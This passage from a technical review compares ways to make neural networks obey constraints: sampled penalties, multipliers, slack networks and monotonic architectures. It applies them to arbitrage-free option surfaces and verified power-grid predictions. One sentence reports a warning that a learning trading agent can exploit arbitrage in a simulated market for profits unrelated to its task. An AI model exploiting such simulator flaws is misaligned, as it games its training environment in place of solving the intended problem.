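The penalty removed nearly all of the violation. The remaining downward stretches lower the curve by a total of about two millionths on average, compared with the drop of 0.27 in the true function. Anyone who only wants a plausible curve can ignore that, but the curve still broke the rule somewhere in 98 of 100 runs.

Plain multipliers did no better, and their largest violations were about five times as large. The augmented Lagrangian passed in 73 of 100 runs, so its average over all runs understates the violations in the 27 that failed. In those, the largest violation must have averaged about 0.00085. The always-increasing architecture had the lowest fit error of the constrained methods and took less time than the penalty.

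### Drift

Wiedemann and colleagues attribute these failures to constraint drift, a cycle in which the data loss pushes points that satisfy the constraint back into violation. Here, fitting the data in the middle third repeatedly pushes the slope below zero. Multipliers do not stop the cycle, because they shrink towards zero while their constraints are satisfied. The final network depends on where in the cycle training stops.

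The violation rate alone does not prove this. A rate of 0.6% corresponds to a length of 0.012, hardly more than one gap between constraint points, so the violations could also lie between them. Plots of the slope over the last 500 steps are better evidence, because they show violations appearing and disappearing after the fit has settled. In a separate safety experiment without a data loss, the penalty reached zero and the parameters then stopped changing.

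A larger margin is an obvious remedy. The ε of one millionth was about 1/300 of the average largest violation, so an ε of 0.001 might have offset most of the drift. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, had the same problem with a penalty that started at a slope of exactly zero. The smallest slope in the domain always ended slightly below zero, so they included a small positive constant in the penalty.

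### Overfitting to the constraint points

The second failure appeared when Wiedemann and colleagues replaced the softplus units with sine functions. They kept the same task and 200 constraint points, and ran each method ten times.

| Method | Runs with no violation | Test points in violation | Sampled maximum violation | Fit error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 10 | 37% | 43 | 0.000001 | 7.3 |
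| Linear penalty | 0 of 10 | 1.6% | 0.38 | 0.068 | 17.4 |
| Lagrange multipliers | 0 of 10 | 49% | 1,000 | 3.3 | 48.3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1 of 10 | 30% | 23 | 2.0 | 53.3 |
| Slack network | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 | 69.6 |
| Always-increasing architecture (softplus) | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 23.1 |

Without a constraint, the sine network passes through nearly every noisy observation and swings steeply between them. The penalty suppresses most of this, but the mean largest violation is still 0.38, compared with 0.00032 for the smooth network. In the run that Wiedemann and colleagues plot, the sampled penalty falls almost to zero while violations still appear in the 10,000-point test, a failure they call constraint-grid overfitting.

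The size of the dips shows why the type of network matters. The midpoint between two constraint points is about 0.005 from each. To drop from 0 to −0.38 over that distance, the slope must change by about 70 per unit of x. A drop to −0.00032 needs a rate of only 0.06.

Drift produces violations at the constraint points, so the penalty keeps returning in the training log. Overfitting doesn't show in the log and can be detected only by testing the network at other inputs. The two failures also need different remedies. A margin of 0.001 could offset the smooth network's drift, but the sine network would need a margin of about 0.4. Drawing new constraint points at each step prevents overfitting to a fixed set but doesn't prevent drift.

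The multiplier methods mostly failed to fit the data. An error of 3.3 is large for a function that ranges from 0 to 7. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the failure to the sine network's slope, which varied too rapidly for the multiplier updates to work. The result weakens Ramirez and colleagues' case for replacing penalties with multipliers, at least for constraints on derivatives at many points.

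### A second network as the target

The slack network is Wiedemann and colleagues' answer to both failures. It is a second network s(x) that can only output values of at least ε, for example because its last step squares a number and adds ε. In place of the penalty, the loss contains the average over the constraint points of

½ · (g(x) − s(x))².

Each training step updates both networks, moving the slack network's outputs and the main network's slopes towards each other. The slack network's output, s, is always positive. If the slope at some point is −0.3 and s is 0.1, the new term raises the slope. If the slope is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the term lowers it slightly, whereas a penalty would have no effect. The term therefore keeps slopes that already satisfy the constraint near a valid target, which prevents them from drifting.

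The method works only because the slack network cannot match the slopes perfectly. If s could take any shape, the best choice would be s(x) = g(x) wherever g(x) is at least ε, and s(x) = ε elsewhere. The loss would then equal a quadratic penalty, with the same weaknesses. A slack network of limited size leaves a mismatch between s and g even where the constraint holds. It also tends to produce smooth profiles, which makes narrow dips between constraint points less likely.

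In practice, the software divides the mismatch by s(x), or by a fixed minimum where s(x) is smaller. Slopes in this task range from near 0 to about 12, so a plain squared difference would mostly reflect the steep parts, where a violation is unlikely.

The second network roughly doubles the number of parameters. Training took 38% longer than with the penalty in the smooth case, and four times as long with sine units. The designer must also choose the slack network's size. A very narrow slack network flattens detail that the data support, and a very wide one can destabilise training. In one test, a softplus slack network with 256 units per layer collapsed to an output of zero. The main network then became almost constant, which satisfies the rule, but its fit error rose above 1.

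The test found zero violations at 10,000 points, and Wiedemann and colleagues state that nothing certifies the inputs in between. The covering argument could prove that there are none there either, but only if the margin is large enough. The test points are 0.0002 apart, so a smallest slope of one millionth would be enough only if the slope changed by no more than 0.01 per unit of x. The true function's slope changes much faster than that at the edge of the middle third, where it falls from about 12 to −0.4.

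### Architectures that can only increase or only curve upwards

The always-increasing architecture gets its guarantee from the signs of its weights. Suppose every weight is non-negative and no unit's output falls when its input rises. A larger x then gives each unit in the first layer an equal or larger output, and the same follows for each later layer in turn. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this argument as a short induction over the layers. It holds for any non-negative weights, so training cannot produce a network whose output falls as x rises.

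With common activation functions, the oldest version of this design can only represent convex functions, so it cannot fit a curve that climbs, levels off and climbs again. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that these activations are convex as well as increasing, and that non-negative weights preserve convexity. Newer designs, including the one Wiedemann and colleagues tested, remove this limit by combining activations of different shapes.

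Other constructions reach the same guarantee in different ways:

- *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) limits the network's Lipschitz constant. If no slope can be below −λ, adding λx to the output makes every slope non-negative. The paper notes that strong regularisation alone would not, in general, make a network monotonic.
- Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use a network that learns a separate curve for each connection. They pass the curve's coefficients through an exponential, so that every parameter setting gives an increasing function.
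- *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) combines maxima, increasing subnetworks and a final minimum. It proves that such networks can approximate any continuous increasing function with bounded partial derivatives.

The standard design for convexity is the input-convex network, which has non-negative weights between its layers and convex, non-decreasing activations. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying a convex, non-decreasing activation preserves convexity. Being restricted to convex functions is a drawback for a network that only needs to be increasing, but this task requires it.

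### Convexity in two to five dimensions

Wiedemann and colleagues used the input-convex network as a reference in a test with more inputs. The task was to fit 1,000 noisy observations of a convex function with two, three, four or five inputs. A violation is a negative eigenvalue in the matrix of second derivatives, which means that the fitted function curves downwards in some direction.

This time the researchers drew 10,000 new constraint points at every step, or 100 million over the training run, so the network could not overfit to a fixed grid. They tested each network at 10 million other points. The table gives averages over five runs per dimension.

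| Inputs | Largest violation, no constraint | Largest violation, penalty | Largest violation, slack network | Fit error, penalty | Fit error, slack network | Fit error, input-convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.021 | 0.0010 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.27 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.11 |

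Every penalised run had violations, even with two inputs. The average largest violation grew from about 0.002 with two inputs to 0.26 with five. The four-input figure varies so much between runs that the table shows no real difference between four and five inputs. The slack network had no measured violations in five of five runs with two inputs and three of five with three, but it had measured violations in every run with four or five.

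Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the trend to sparser sampling in higher dimensions. Ten thousand points amount to 100 along each axis of a square, but only about six along each axis of a five-dimensional cube. However, with five inputs, the penalised networks broke the constraint at 0.6% of the test points, so a new batch of 10,000 constraint points would contain about 60 violations. The penalty therefore had violations to correct at every step and still did not eliminate them. The samples mostly miss the largest violations. The downward curvature was only about 0.01 at a typical violating point, but about 25 times larger at the deepest violation found.

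The input-convex network satisfied the constraint in every run, but its fit error with five inputs was nearly twice that of the penalised network. In the one-dimensional test, the hard constraint had given a better fit than the penalty. The effect of a guarantee on fit therefore depends on the architecture available to enforce the constraint, and input-convex networks are known to train slowly.

### Earlier penalties for increasing functions

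In 1997, a year after publishing the monotonicity hint with Abu-Mostafa, Sill wrote that the method enforced monotonicity only approximately and could take a lot of computation. He proposed a network whose structure guarantees monotonicity.

When penalties came back into use with deep learning, researchers had to decide at which points to apply them. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) evaluates slopes at the training examples. It sums the slopes over all inputs that should raise the output, so a positive slope in one input can offset a negative slope in another.

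Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, showed that the choice of penalty points determines where the trained network is monotonic, and that earlier penalties achieved this only in a small part of the input space. Penalties at the training examples work only near those examples. Uniformly random points leave the interior poorly covered when there are many inputs, because most of them lie near the boundary. With 20 inputs between 0 and 1, 88% of random points have at least one coordinate within 0.05 of an edge. Their remedy, described in the workshop version, *Not Too Close and Not Too Far*, mixes pairs of training examples and random points to produce constraint points both inside and outside the region occupied by the data. The resulting networks were monotonic in a larger volume, but not in the whole domain.

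Random sampling does not guarantee that a penalty detects every violation. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), which prices bonds that pay out less after a natural disaster, defines its penalty as an average over the whole input domain. If the network's slopes are continuous, a zero average rules out violations everywhere, because a slope with the wrong sign at one input also has the wrong sign in a small neighbourhood, which makes the average positive. But training only estimates this average from a finite sample, and the estimate can be zero when the average is not.

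### Proving that a network increases

Liu and colleagues trained ordinary networks of rectified linear units with a quadratic penalty at 1,024 new random points per step. Because the penalty gives no guarantee between sampled points, they then calculated the smallest slope anywhere in the domain. If it was negative, they multiplied the penalty weight by ten and trained again. Otherwise, the calculation proved that the network never decreased.

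The calculation is possible because the slope of such a network takes only finitely many values. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit is either on or off, and the slope is the sum of the contributions from the units that are on. The bump network in the previous section has only the slopes 0, 333 and −333. A mixed-integer solver represents each unit by a variable that is 0 or 1 and searches for the lowest slope among the on-off patterns that inputs in the domain can produce. If that slope is not negative, the network is monotonic throughout the domain.

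For 100 hidden units, the proof took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. With around 1,000 units, finding an exact answer becomes impractical, but the solver can stop early with a lower bound, and a bound of zero or more is enough to complete the proof. Liu and colleagues handled deeper networks by splitting them into two-layer blocks and requiring each block to be monotonic. This is stricter than necessary, because a network can increase overall even if one of its blocks does not.

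The certified networks were at least as accurate as the alternatives. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, they reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for networks with non-negative weights. In one certified network, 43% of the paths from input to output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of the weights would not have been enough to prove the network monotonic.

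For the same data set, the predicted risk should rise with each of four counts of past offences. A penalised network passed a quick check for one person, in which the researchers varied each count separately, but the solver found a combination of lower counts that gave a higher predicted risk.

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) also uses a solver, but to correct individual predictions. Without any constraint, up to half of the data points had a counterexample to monotonicity in networks that predict a car's fuel economy, and the share reached 98% on other data sets.

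The correction replaces each prediction with the highest output for any input that is equal or lower in the features that should raise the prediction. The corrected function never decreases as those features increase. Each corrected prediction takes up to a few seconds. This is faster than finding the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the domain, which took 48 minutes for a single feature, because the solver only has to search from one given input. On the fuel data, the mean squared error was 9.33 before the correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it.

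Whether such guarantees reduce accuracy depends on which models are compared. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, points out that many credit-scoring systems are already monotonic throughout, because they feed averages and maxima of past exposures into tree models whose output can only increase with those inputs. In that setting, comparing a constrained network with an unconstrained one measures the effect on accuracy of a guarantee that the existing system already has. Tan also notes that the violations a penalty leaves depend on the input and are difficult to audit.

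### What makes an option surface consistent

The main application in Wiedemann and colleagues' study is option pricing, where even small violations have consequences. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share or index at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date, the expiry. Traders usually quote its price as an implied volatility, the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula gives that price. The market offers only certain strikes and expiries, and a volatility surface supplies implied volatilities for the others.

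The filled-in prices must not allow static arbitrage, meaning a combination of options that cannot lose money and may make some. Suppose a surface gives prices of 14, 9 and 3 for calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 and the same expiry. A trader buys one 90 call and one 110 call for 17 in total and sells two 100 calls for 18. The trader keeps the difference of 1, and at expiry the position pays up to 10 if the share price is between 90 and 110 and nothing otherwise. To exclude this trade, known as butterfly arbitrage, the call price must be a convex function of the strike.

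The other condition is that, ignoring interest and dividends, a call must cost at least as much as a shorter-dated call with the same strike. If a one-year call costs 8 and a six-month call with the same strike costs 8.50, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep 0.50, because the longer option covers anything the trader may owe on the shorter one. *DYSANOS* (Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) works through this calendar arbitrage and the trades for other violations step by step.

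A network that outputs volatilities needs these conditions in terms of volatility. Gatheral and Jacquier (2012), in *Arbitrage-free SVI volatility surfaces*, use the total variance w, which is the squared volatility times the time to expiry. Calendar arbitrage is absent if w never falls as the expiry moves later, with the strike held at a fixed ratio to the forward price (the price agreed today for delivery at expiry). For a single expiry, let k be the logarithm of that ratio. Butterfly arbitrage is absent if

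g(k) = (1 − k·w′/(2w))² − (w′²/4)·(1/w + 1/4) + w″/2 ≥ 0

for every k, together with a condition on very high strikes. The value of g(k) has the same sign as the probability density that the option prices imply for the share price at expiry, so a violation amounts to a negative probability.

No one can judge this condition by eye. Gatheral and Jacquier give an example, credited to Axel Vogt, in which a formula that traders commonly use produces a smooth, convex curve of total variance. At k = 0.8, or a strike of about 2.2 times the forward price, g is roughly −0.03.

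### Why a small violation matters to a pricing model

Banks use volatility surfaces to price more complicated contracts. A standard method derives a local volatility, which is the volatility at a given future time and share price. Its square is the calendar margin divided by the butterfly margin. If the calendar margin is 0.04 and the butterfly margin is 0.001, the square is 40 and the local volatility is 632%, which is too high to be useful. If the butterfly margin is −0.001 instead, the square is −40 and no local volatility exists, so even a violation this small can stop the calculation.

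The surfaces also serve as simulated markets in which software learns to trade. Buehler and colleagues warn that a learning agent can exploit an arbitrage in the simulation and make profits unrelated to the problem it was meant to solve. Because the agent searches for profitable trades, it can find such violations even when they are rare.

Penalties have nonetheless been the usual method for neural volatility surfaces. In *Deep Smoothing of the Implied Volatility Surface*, Ackerer, Tagasovska and Vatter (2019) described their soft constraints as "guaranteeing the absence of arbitrage opportunities". Buehler and colleagues list that work among the methods that, to their knowledge, cannot strictly guarantee that absence. *Meta-Learning Neural Process for Implied Volatility Surfaces with SABR-induced Priors* (2025) reports significant butterfly violations in a baseline network on data from 9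 March 2020 and calls it "unusable in practice". A version trained in two stages passed the same test on that day's data.

*Universal Diffusion Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) still penalises violations on a grid of strikes and expiries. A zero penalty rules out arbitrage between the options on the grid but does not determine the prices in between. Straight-line interpolation of the option prices would extend the absence of arbitrage to all strikes. However, Buehler and colleagues note that it gives every option off the grid its highest arbitrage-free price and implies that the share price can only end at one of the grid's strikes.

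### Violations on trained, interpolated and new surfaces

Wiedemann and colleagues trained one network on 251 daily surfaces of Nasdaq-100 options from August 2024 to August 2025. Each day has its own code of 32 numbers, which training adjusts along with the network. The network takes the code, a time to expiry and a strike, and returns a volatility. New codes produce new surfaces, so the constraint has to hold over a 34-dimensional domain. Each training step covered only eight surfaces, with 10,000 constraint points for expiry and strike.

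They tested the 251 trained codes, 100 blends of two trained codes, and 100 codes drawn from a distribution fitted to the trained ones. They checked both conditions for each code on a grid of 40,000 points. Each cell in the three middle columns gives the share of points in violation and the largest violation.

| Method | Fit error | Trained | Interpolated | Newly sampled | Time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
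| Penalty | 0.0100 | 0.056%; 0.0027 | 0.033%; 0.0016 | 0.049%; 0.0028 | 1.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.0078 | 0.12%; 0.0049 | 0.11%; 0.0044 | 0.15%; 0.0077 | 1.2 |
| Slack network | 0.0069 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1.3 |

With the penalty, an average surface violates the conditions at about 20 of its 40,000 grid points. The new surfaces violate them no more than the trained ones do, so the problem also affects familiar codes. The largest violations, about 0.003, are large enough to make a local volatility undefined. The augmented Lagrangian, which uses a network to supply the multipliers, fits the data better than the penalty but violates the conditions more often and by larger amounts.

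The slack network had no measured violations and the lowest fit error, about 0.7 percentage points of volatility compared with 1.0 for the penalty. It fitted slightly worse than the penalty in the one-dimensional test, so this advantage may be specific to the task. The table gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs.

By the formula for clean random tests, zero violations on 100 random codes shows with 95% confidence that at most 3% of newly sampled surfaces have a violation at a grid point. A bank that generated 10,000 surfaces could still have up to 300 faulty ones. Testing 10,000 random codes without finding a violation would lower the limit to 0.03%, but would not check strikes and expiries between the grid points.

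*SANOS* (2026), by Buehler, Horvath and colleagues, avoids this uncertainty by writing each call price as a weighted average of Black–Scholes prices. Every Black–Scholes price is convex in the strike, so the average is too, and further conditions on the weights exclude calendar arbitrage. An equivalent form of the model requires only that its parameters be positive, which a network's output layer can easily ensure. *DYSANOS* builds on this to generate sequences of surfaces, using 891 daily surfaces of S&P 500 options. Every surface it generates is free of static arbitrage at all strikes and expiries.

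Wiedemann and colleagues object that earlier arbitrage-free architectures matched market data poorly, which limited their use. Buehler and colleagues report that their construction fits observed bid and ask prices across the whole surface. The two groups used different indices and different measures of fit, so their results do not show which approach is more accurate.

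## Predicting power grid settings within operating limits

Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should produce. The optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest settings that meet demand and keep the grid within its limits. It treats the grid as a set of buses, the junctions where generators, consumers and lines meet.

Suppose generator A produces power at $20 per megawatt-hour and generator B at $50. Each can supply up to 100 MW, and a city next to B needs 150 MW. The cheapest plan runs A at 100 MW and B at 50 MW, for $4,500 an hour. If the line from A to the city can carry only 80 MW, A must drop to 80 MW and B must rise to 70 MW, which raises the cost to $5,100 an hour. Running A at 90 MW would save $300 an hour but overload the line by 12.5%.

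In a real grid, each generator has limits on its active power, which does useful work, and its reactive power, which flows back and forth and supports the voltage. Each bus has a permitted voltage range, and each line has a maximum current. The full problem, AC optimal power flow, is non-convex and slow to solve because power depends on products of voltages and currents. A standard solver needs about 3.3 seconds for a benchmark grid with 793 buses, so an operator comparing 10,000 scenarios for wind, sun and demand would wait about nine hours.

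### Networks in place of a solver

A neural network can learn from solved examples and then predict the settings for new demands almost instantly. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikath and colleagues, 2025) trains such networks for grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. A later revision of the study uses 40,000 training scenarios and 5,000 test scenarios per grid, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The largest grid has 503 loads, each with active and reactive demand, so the input domain is a 1,006-dimensional box that no set of constraint points could cover.

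The researchers compared two neural network designs. The first, the power network, predicts each generator's active power and voltage. Finding the line currents then requires solving the power flow equations, so this design is only 40 to 140 times as fast as the solver. The second, the voltage network, predicts the voltage at every bus, and direct formulas then give the currents and powers. This design is 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the solver.

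Both designs use a quadratic sampled penalty on the training scenarios. The power network's penalty covers generator power and voltage. The voltage network's penalty also covers reactive power, line currents and any mismatch between the currents entering and leaving a bus.

### Exact worst cases in the linear problem

Researchers first used a simpler problem, DC optimal power flow, to measure how such networks behave between samples. This problem holds the size of each voltage constant and treats the flows as linear. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained networks, without any penalty, for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. They compared the largest violation in 100,000 sampled scenarios with the largest anywhere in the input domain.

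To find the latter, they rewrote each trained network as a mixed-integer program, as Liu and colleagues did to find a network's smallest slope. Take a rectified linear unit whose input z lies between −10 and 30, and call its output y. The program adds a variable b that is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 30b, y ≤ z + 10(1 − b).

If b is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and the second allows this only when z is at most 0. If b is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. The conditions therefore reproduce the unit exactly. When the solver finishes, it returns the demand scenario with the largest violation and a proof that no scenario has a larger one.

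The networks had 150 hidden units, which gives about 10⁴⁵ on-off patterns, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once. On average, the calculation took about five minutes on a laptop. The table shows four of the seven grids, with violations in megawatts.

| Grid | Generators, sampled maximum | Generators, worst case | Lines, sampled maximum | Lines, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
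| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across the seven grids, the worst case averaged 6.7 times the sampled maximum. For the lines of the 118-bus grid, it was 32.7 times the sampled maximum. For the 57-bus grid, the calculation proved that no demand in the domain overloads a line.

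To speed up the search, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that was always on or always off in the sampled scenarios, which was 56.5% of all units. This weakens the results slightly, because a demand between the samples could still switch one of these units, and the figures are exact only if no such demand does.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the input domain, which suggests training the network on a wider range of demands than it will face in use. When the researchers narrowed the tested range from 60–100% to 68–92% of maximum load, every worst case on three grids fell below 20% of its original size.

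### What sampled penalties achieved

The networks in that study had no penalty, so the results do not show how much one would have helped. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, tested a penalty on three grids. They added 50,000 constraint points to the training data and penalised violations of the generator limits. They then calculated the worst case with a mixed-integer program. The table gives the largest generator violation in megawatts.

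| Grid | No penalty | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty | Exponential penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 365 | 265 | 195 | 144 |
| 118 buses | 572 | 246 | 209 | 177 |
| 162 buses | 1,725 | 861 | 792 | 672 |

The sampled penalties reduced the worst-case violation on every grid but did not eliminate it. Steeper penalties, which penalize large violations more heavily, worked better. The best result for the 162-bus grid still left a worst-case violation of 672 MW, or 9% of the grid's maximum load.

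Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several penalty weights and kept those with the smallest worst-case generator violation, as computed by the verifier. A designer who can only test on samples might choose differently. On the 39-bus grid, the linear penalty left an average violation of 0.44 MW on test scenarios and the quadratic penalty 2.13 MW, but the quadratic penalty had the smaller worst-case violation. The most elaborate version, which penalised violations of every condition for an optimal solution, reduced the worst line overload on the 162-bus grid from 1,224 to 475 MW. Training with the extra terms and constraint points took almost three times as long.

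A year later, *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) moved the exact calculation into training. At each step, the mixed-integer solver finds the worst demand and the on-off pattern at that demand. Holding that pattern fixed leaves a linear problem, which the software uses to compute how the worst violation changes with the network's weights. Training can then reduce the worst violation directly instead of an average over samples. However, this requires solving a hard search problem at every step. The paper also proposes a faster version that trains the network normally first and then reduces the worst case.

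The exact method is hard to apply to the AC problem because products of voltages turn the mixed-integer program into a quadratic one, which Giraud and colleagues describe as intractable for realistic grids. They therefore used an upper bound on the worst violation, which is much faster to compute.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

The bounds come from CROWN, a method that replaces each unit of the network with straight lines above and below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the procedure, which a network with two hidden units can illustrate. Suppose demand d lies between 60 and 100 MW, and the network sets a generator to

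P(d) = 50 + r(d − 70) − r(d − 80),

where r is the rectified linear unit. The output is 50 MW up to a demand of 70 MW, rises to 60 MW at a demand of 80 MW, and then stays there. If the generator's limit is 62 MW, the network obeys it everywhere with a margin of at least 2 MW. The verifier has to prove this without testing every demand.

The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which passes a separate range through each unit. The first unit's input lies between −10 and 30, so its output lies between 0 and 30. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 20. The highest value these ranges allow for P is 50 + 30 − 0 = 80 MW, which is 18 MW over the limit. This bound is loose because it combines outputs that occur at different demands. The first unit outputs 30 only when d is 100, and the second unit then outputs 20, not 0.

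CROWN keeps the dependence on d. Between −10 and 30, the graph of r lies on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints. For the first unit, this gives

r(d − 70) ≤ 0.75 · (d − 60).

The second unit enters with a minus sign, so an upper bound on P needs a lower bound on that unit. Any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph of r, so r(d − 80) ≥ α · (d − 80). Together, these give

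P(d) ≤ 50 + 0.75 · (d − 60) − α · (d − 80).

The limit on the output is now linear in the demand d, so it reaches its maximum at one end of the demand interval. With α = 1, the limit is 85 − 0.25d, which is at most 70 MW. With α = 0.75, d cancels out and the limit is 65 MW at every demand. No other slope gives a lower maximum. α-CROWN is the version of the method that searches for the best slopes.

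In a deeper network, the software starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. It replaces each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until only the inputs remain. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Multiplication also has linear upper and lower limits, so the method can handle the products in the power flow formulas. It can also handle derivatives, so it works for the residuals of differential equations.

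### Splitting the input domain

The bound of 65 MW is still 3 MW above the limit, although the network never exceeds 60 MW. Branch-and-bound closes this gap by splitting the domain and bounding each part separately.

The demand range can be split at 80 MW. In the lower half, the second unit is always off and the first unit's input lies between −10 and 10. The line that bounds the first unit's output from above is now 0.5 · (d − 60), so P is at most 50 + 0.5 · 20 = 60 MW. In the upper half, both units are always on and need no approximation, so P is exactly 50 + (d − 70) − (d − 80) = 60 MW. P therefore never exceeds 60 MW in either half, which proves that the network obeys the 62 MW limit.

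For larger networks, the verifier keeps splitting the parts it cannot yet certify and also searches them for counterexamples. It can split on whether a particular unit is on or off instead of splitting the inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that simply adding such a condition may not improve the bound, because the method bounds each unit on its own. An extension, β-CROWN, uses Lagrange multipliers to carry the condition through the whole calculation.

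The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units that may be on or off. Giraud and colleagues therefore stopped the search after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. A bound from an unfinished search is still valid but may be far above the true worst case.

### Training on the bound

The bound before splitting is a formula in the network's weights, so the training loss can include a penalty on it. If the two units in the example have output weights s and −s instead of 1 and −1, the bound is 50 + 15s MW and the true maximum is 50 + 10s MW. At s = 1, the bound exceeds the 62 MW limit by 3 MW. Lowering s reduces this excess, and at s = 0.8 the bound is 62 MW and the penalty is zero.

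The original network already obeyed the limit, so a sampled penalty with no added margin would start at zero for any set of constraint points. The bound penalty covers the whole domain, so it can't miss a violation between points. But it also changes networks that already obey the limit. In the example, it lowers the generator's highest output from 60 to 58 MW, which makes the settings worse if 60 MW was the right answer.

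Training can also reduce the bound without reducing the true maximum. If a unit is on for every demand in the domain, its straight-line approximation is exact. A network with more such units has tighter bounds, even if its largest output is the same.

Giraud and colleagues computed α-CROWN bounds in every training epoch and added their weighted sum to the loss. This is still a soft constraint, because the data loss can outweigh it. The guarantee comes from branch-and-bound verification after training. For the power network, the bound penalty covers only the generators' active power and voltage. The other quantities depend on an iterative power flow solver, so the method cannot bound them.

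### Sampled maxima and verified bounds on four grids

Giraud and colleagues trained each design with and without the bound penalty. In the table for the voltage network, the first number in each cell is the largest violation found in the test scenarios, and the second is the verified bound on the violation over the whole domain. Generator power is in units of 100 MW, or the equivalent for reactive power. Voltage is in multiples of the nominal voltage, and line overload is a fraction of the line's limit.

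| Limit | Bound penalty | 57 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses | 793 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power | No | 0.10; 68.89 | 1.21; 70.98 | 3.80; 171.85 | 0.75; 3,820 |
| Active power | Yes | 0.30; 0.73 | 1.48; 2.32 | 3.70; 17.20 | 0.76; 4.66 |
| Reactive power | No | 0.18; 63.06 | 0.13; 69.34 | 0.83; 314.31 | 0.39; 3,559 |
| Reactive power | Yes | 0.20; 3.90 | 0.18; 2.53 | 0.67; 9.22 | 0.54; 6.72 |
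| Line current | No | 0.00; 10.96 | 0.00; 8.25 | 0.13; 5.28 | 0.09; 38.33 |
| Line current | Yes | 0.00; 0.00 | 0.04; 0.61 | 0.36; 0.71 | 0.08; 2.12 |
| Bus voltage | No | 0.00; 3.44 | 0.03; 1.32 | 0.13; 2.73 | 0.01; 53.0 |
| Bus voltage | Yes | 0.00; 0.13 | 0.02; 0.38 | 0.08; 0.37 | 0.05; 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the two numbers in each cell. Without the bound penalty, the two numbers are often too far apart to be useful. For active power on the 793-bus grid, the worst violation lies between 75 MW and 382,000 MW, and the upper figure is about 29 times the grid's total nominal load. The verifier could not rule out errors of that size in the time it had, but this does not show that the network makes them. Giraud and colleagues conclude that verifying the active and reactive power limits is impractical for voltage networks trained without the bound penalty.

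Part of the difficulty comes from the formulas that convert voltages into currents. If the line between two buses has very low reactance, meaning it barely opposes alternating current, a tiny voltage difference between them produces a large current. Giraud and colleagues give an example where a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50, both in the grid's standard units. The formulas magnify any looseness in the voltage bounds by a similar factor.

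With the bound penalty, the ranges become narrow enough to use. The worst active power violation on the 118-bus grid lies between 148 and 232 MW. On the 57-bus grid, the upper bound on line current violations is zero, so no demand in the domain overloads a line. The network trained without the bound penalty may also have had no overloads, but its bound of 10.96 does not rule them out.

The results do not prove that the bound penalty reduced the true worst case. They would if the sampled maximum without the penalty exceeded the verified bound with it, but it does not for any limit on any of the four grids. With the penalty, the sampled maximum rose in nine of the sixteen comparisons and fell in five. Giraud and colleagues interpret the drop in the verified bounds, together with the small loss of accuracy, as a sign that the network has learned the permitted settings more precisely. The sampled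 results don't support that interpretation, since they would also fit a network that is mainly easier to verify. In the linear problem, by contrast, exact calculations showed that the worst case itself had fallen.

The results for the power network are similar for the two quantities that the verifier can bound. The largest active power violation found by sampling was zero, to two decimal places, on all four grids with and without the bound penalty. By the formula for clean random tests, this gives 95% confidence that at most 0.06% of scenarios from the same distribution have a violation large enough to show in the table. The verified bounds cover every demand in the domain.

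| Verified bound, power network | 57 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses | 793 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active power, no bound penalty | 2.37 | 6.06 | 29.73 | 38.86 |
| Active power, bound penalty | 1.31 | 1.14 | 16.50 | 4.11 |
| Reduction | 44.7% | 81.2% | 44.5% | 89.4% |
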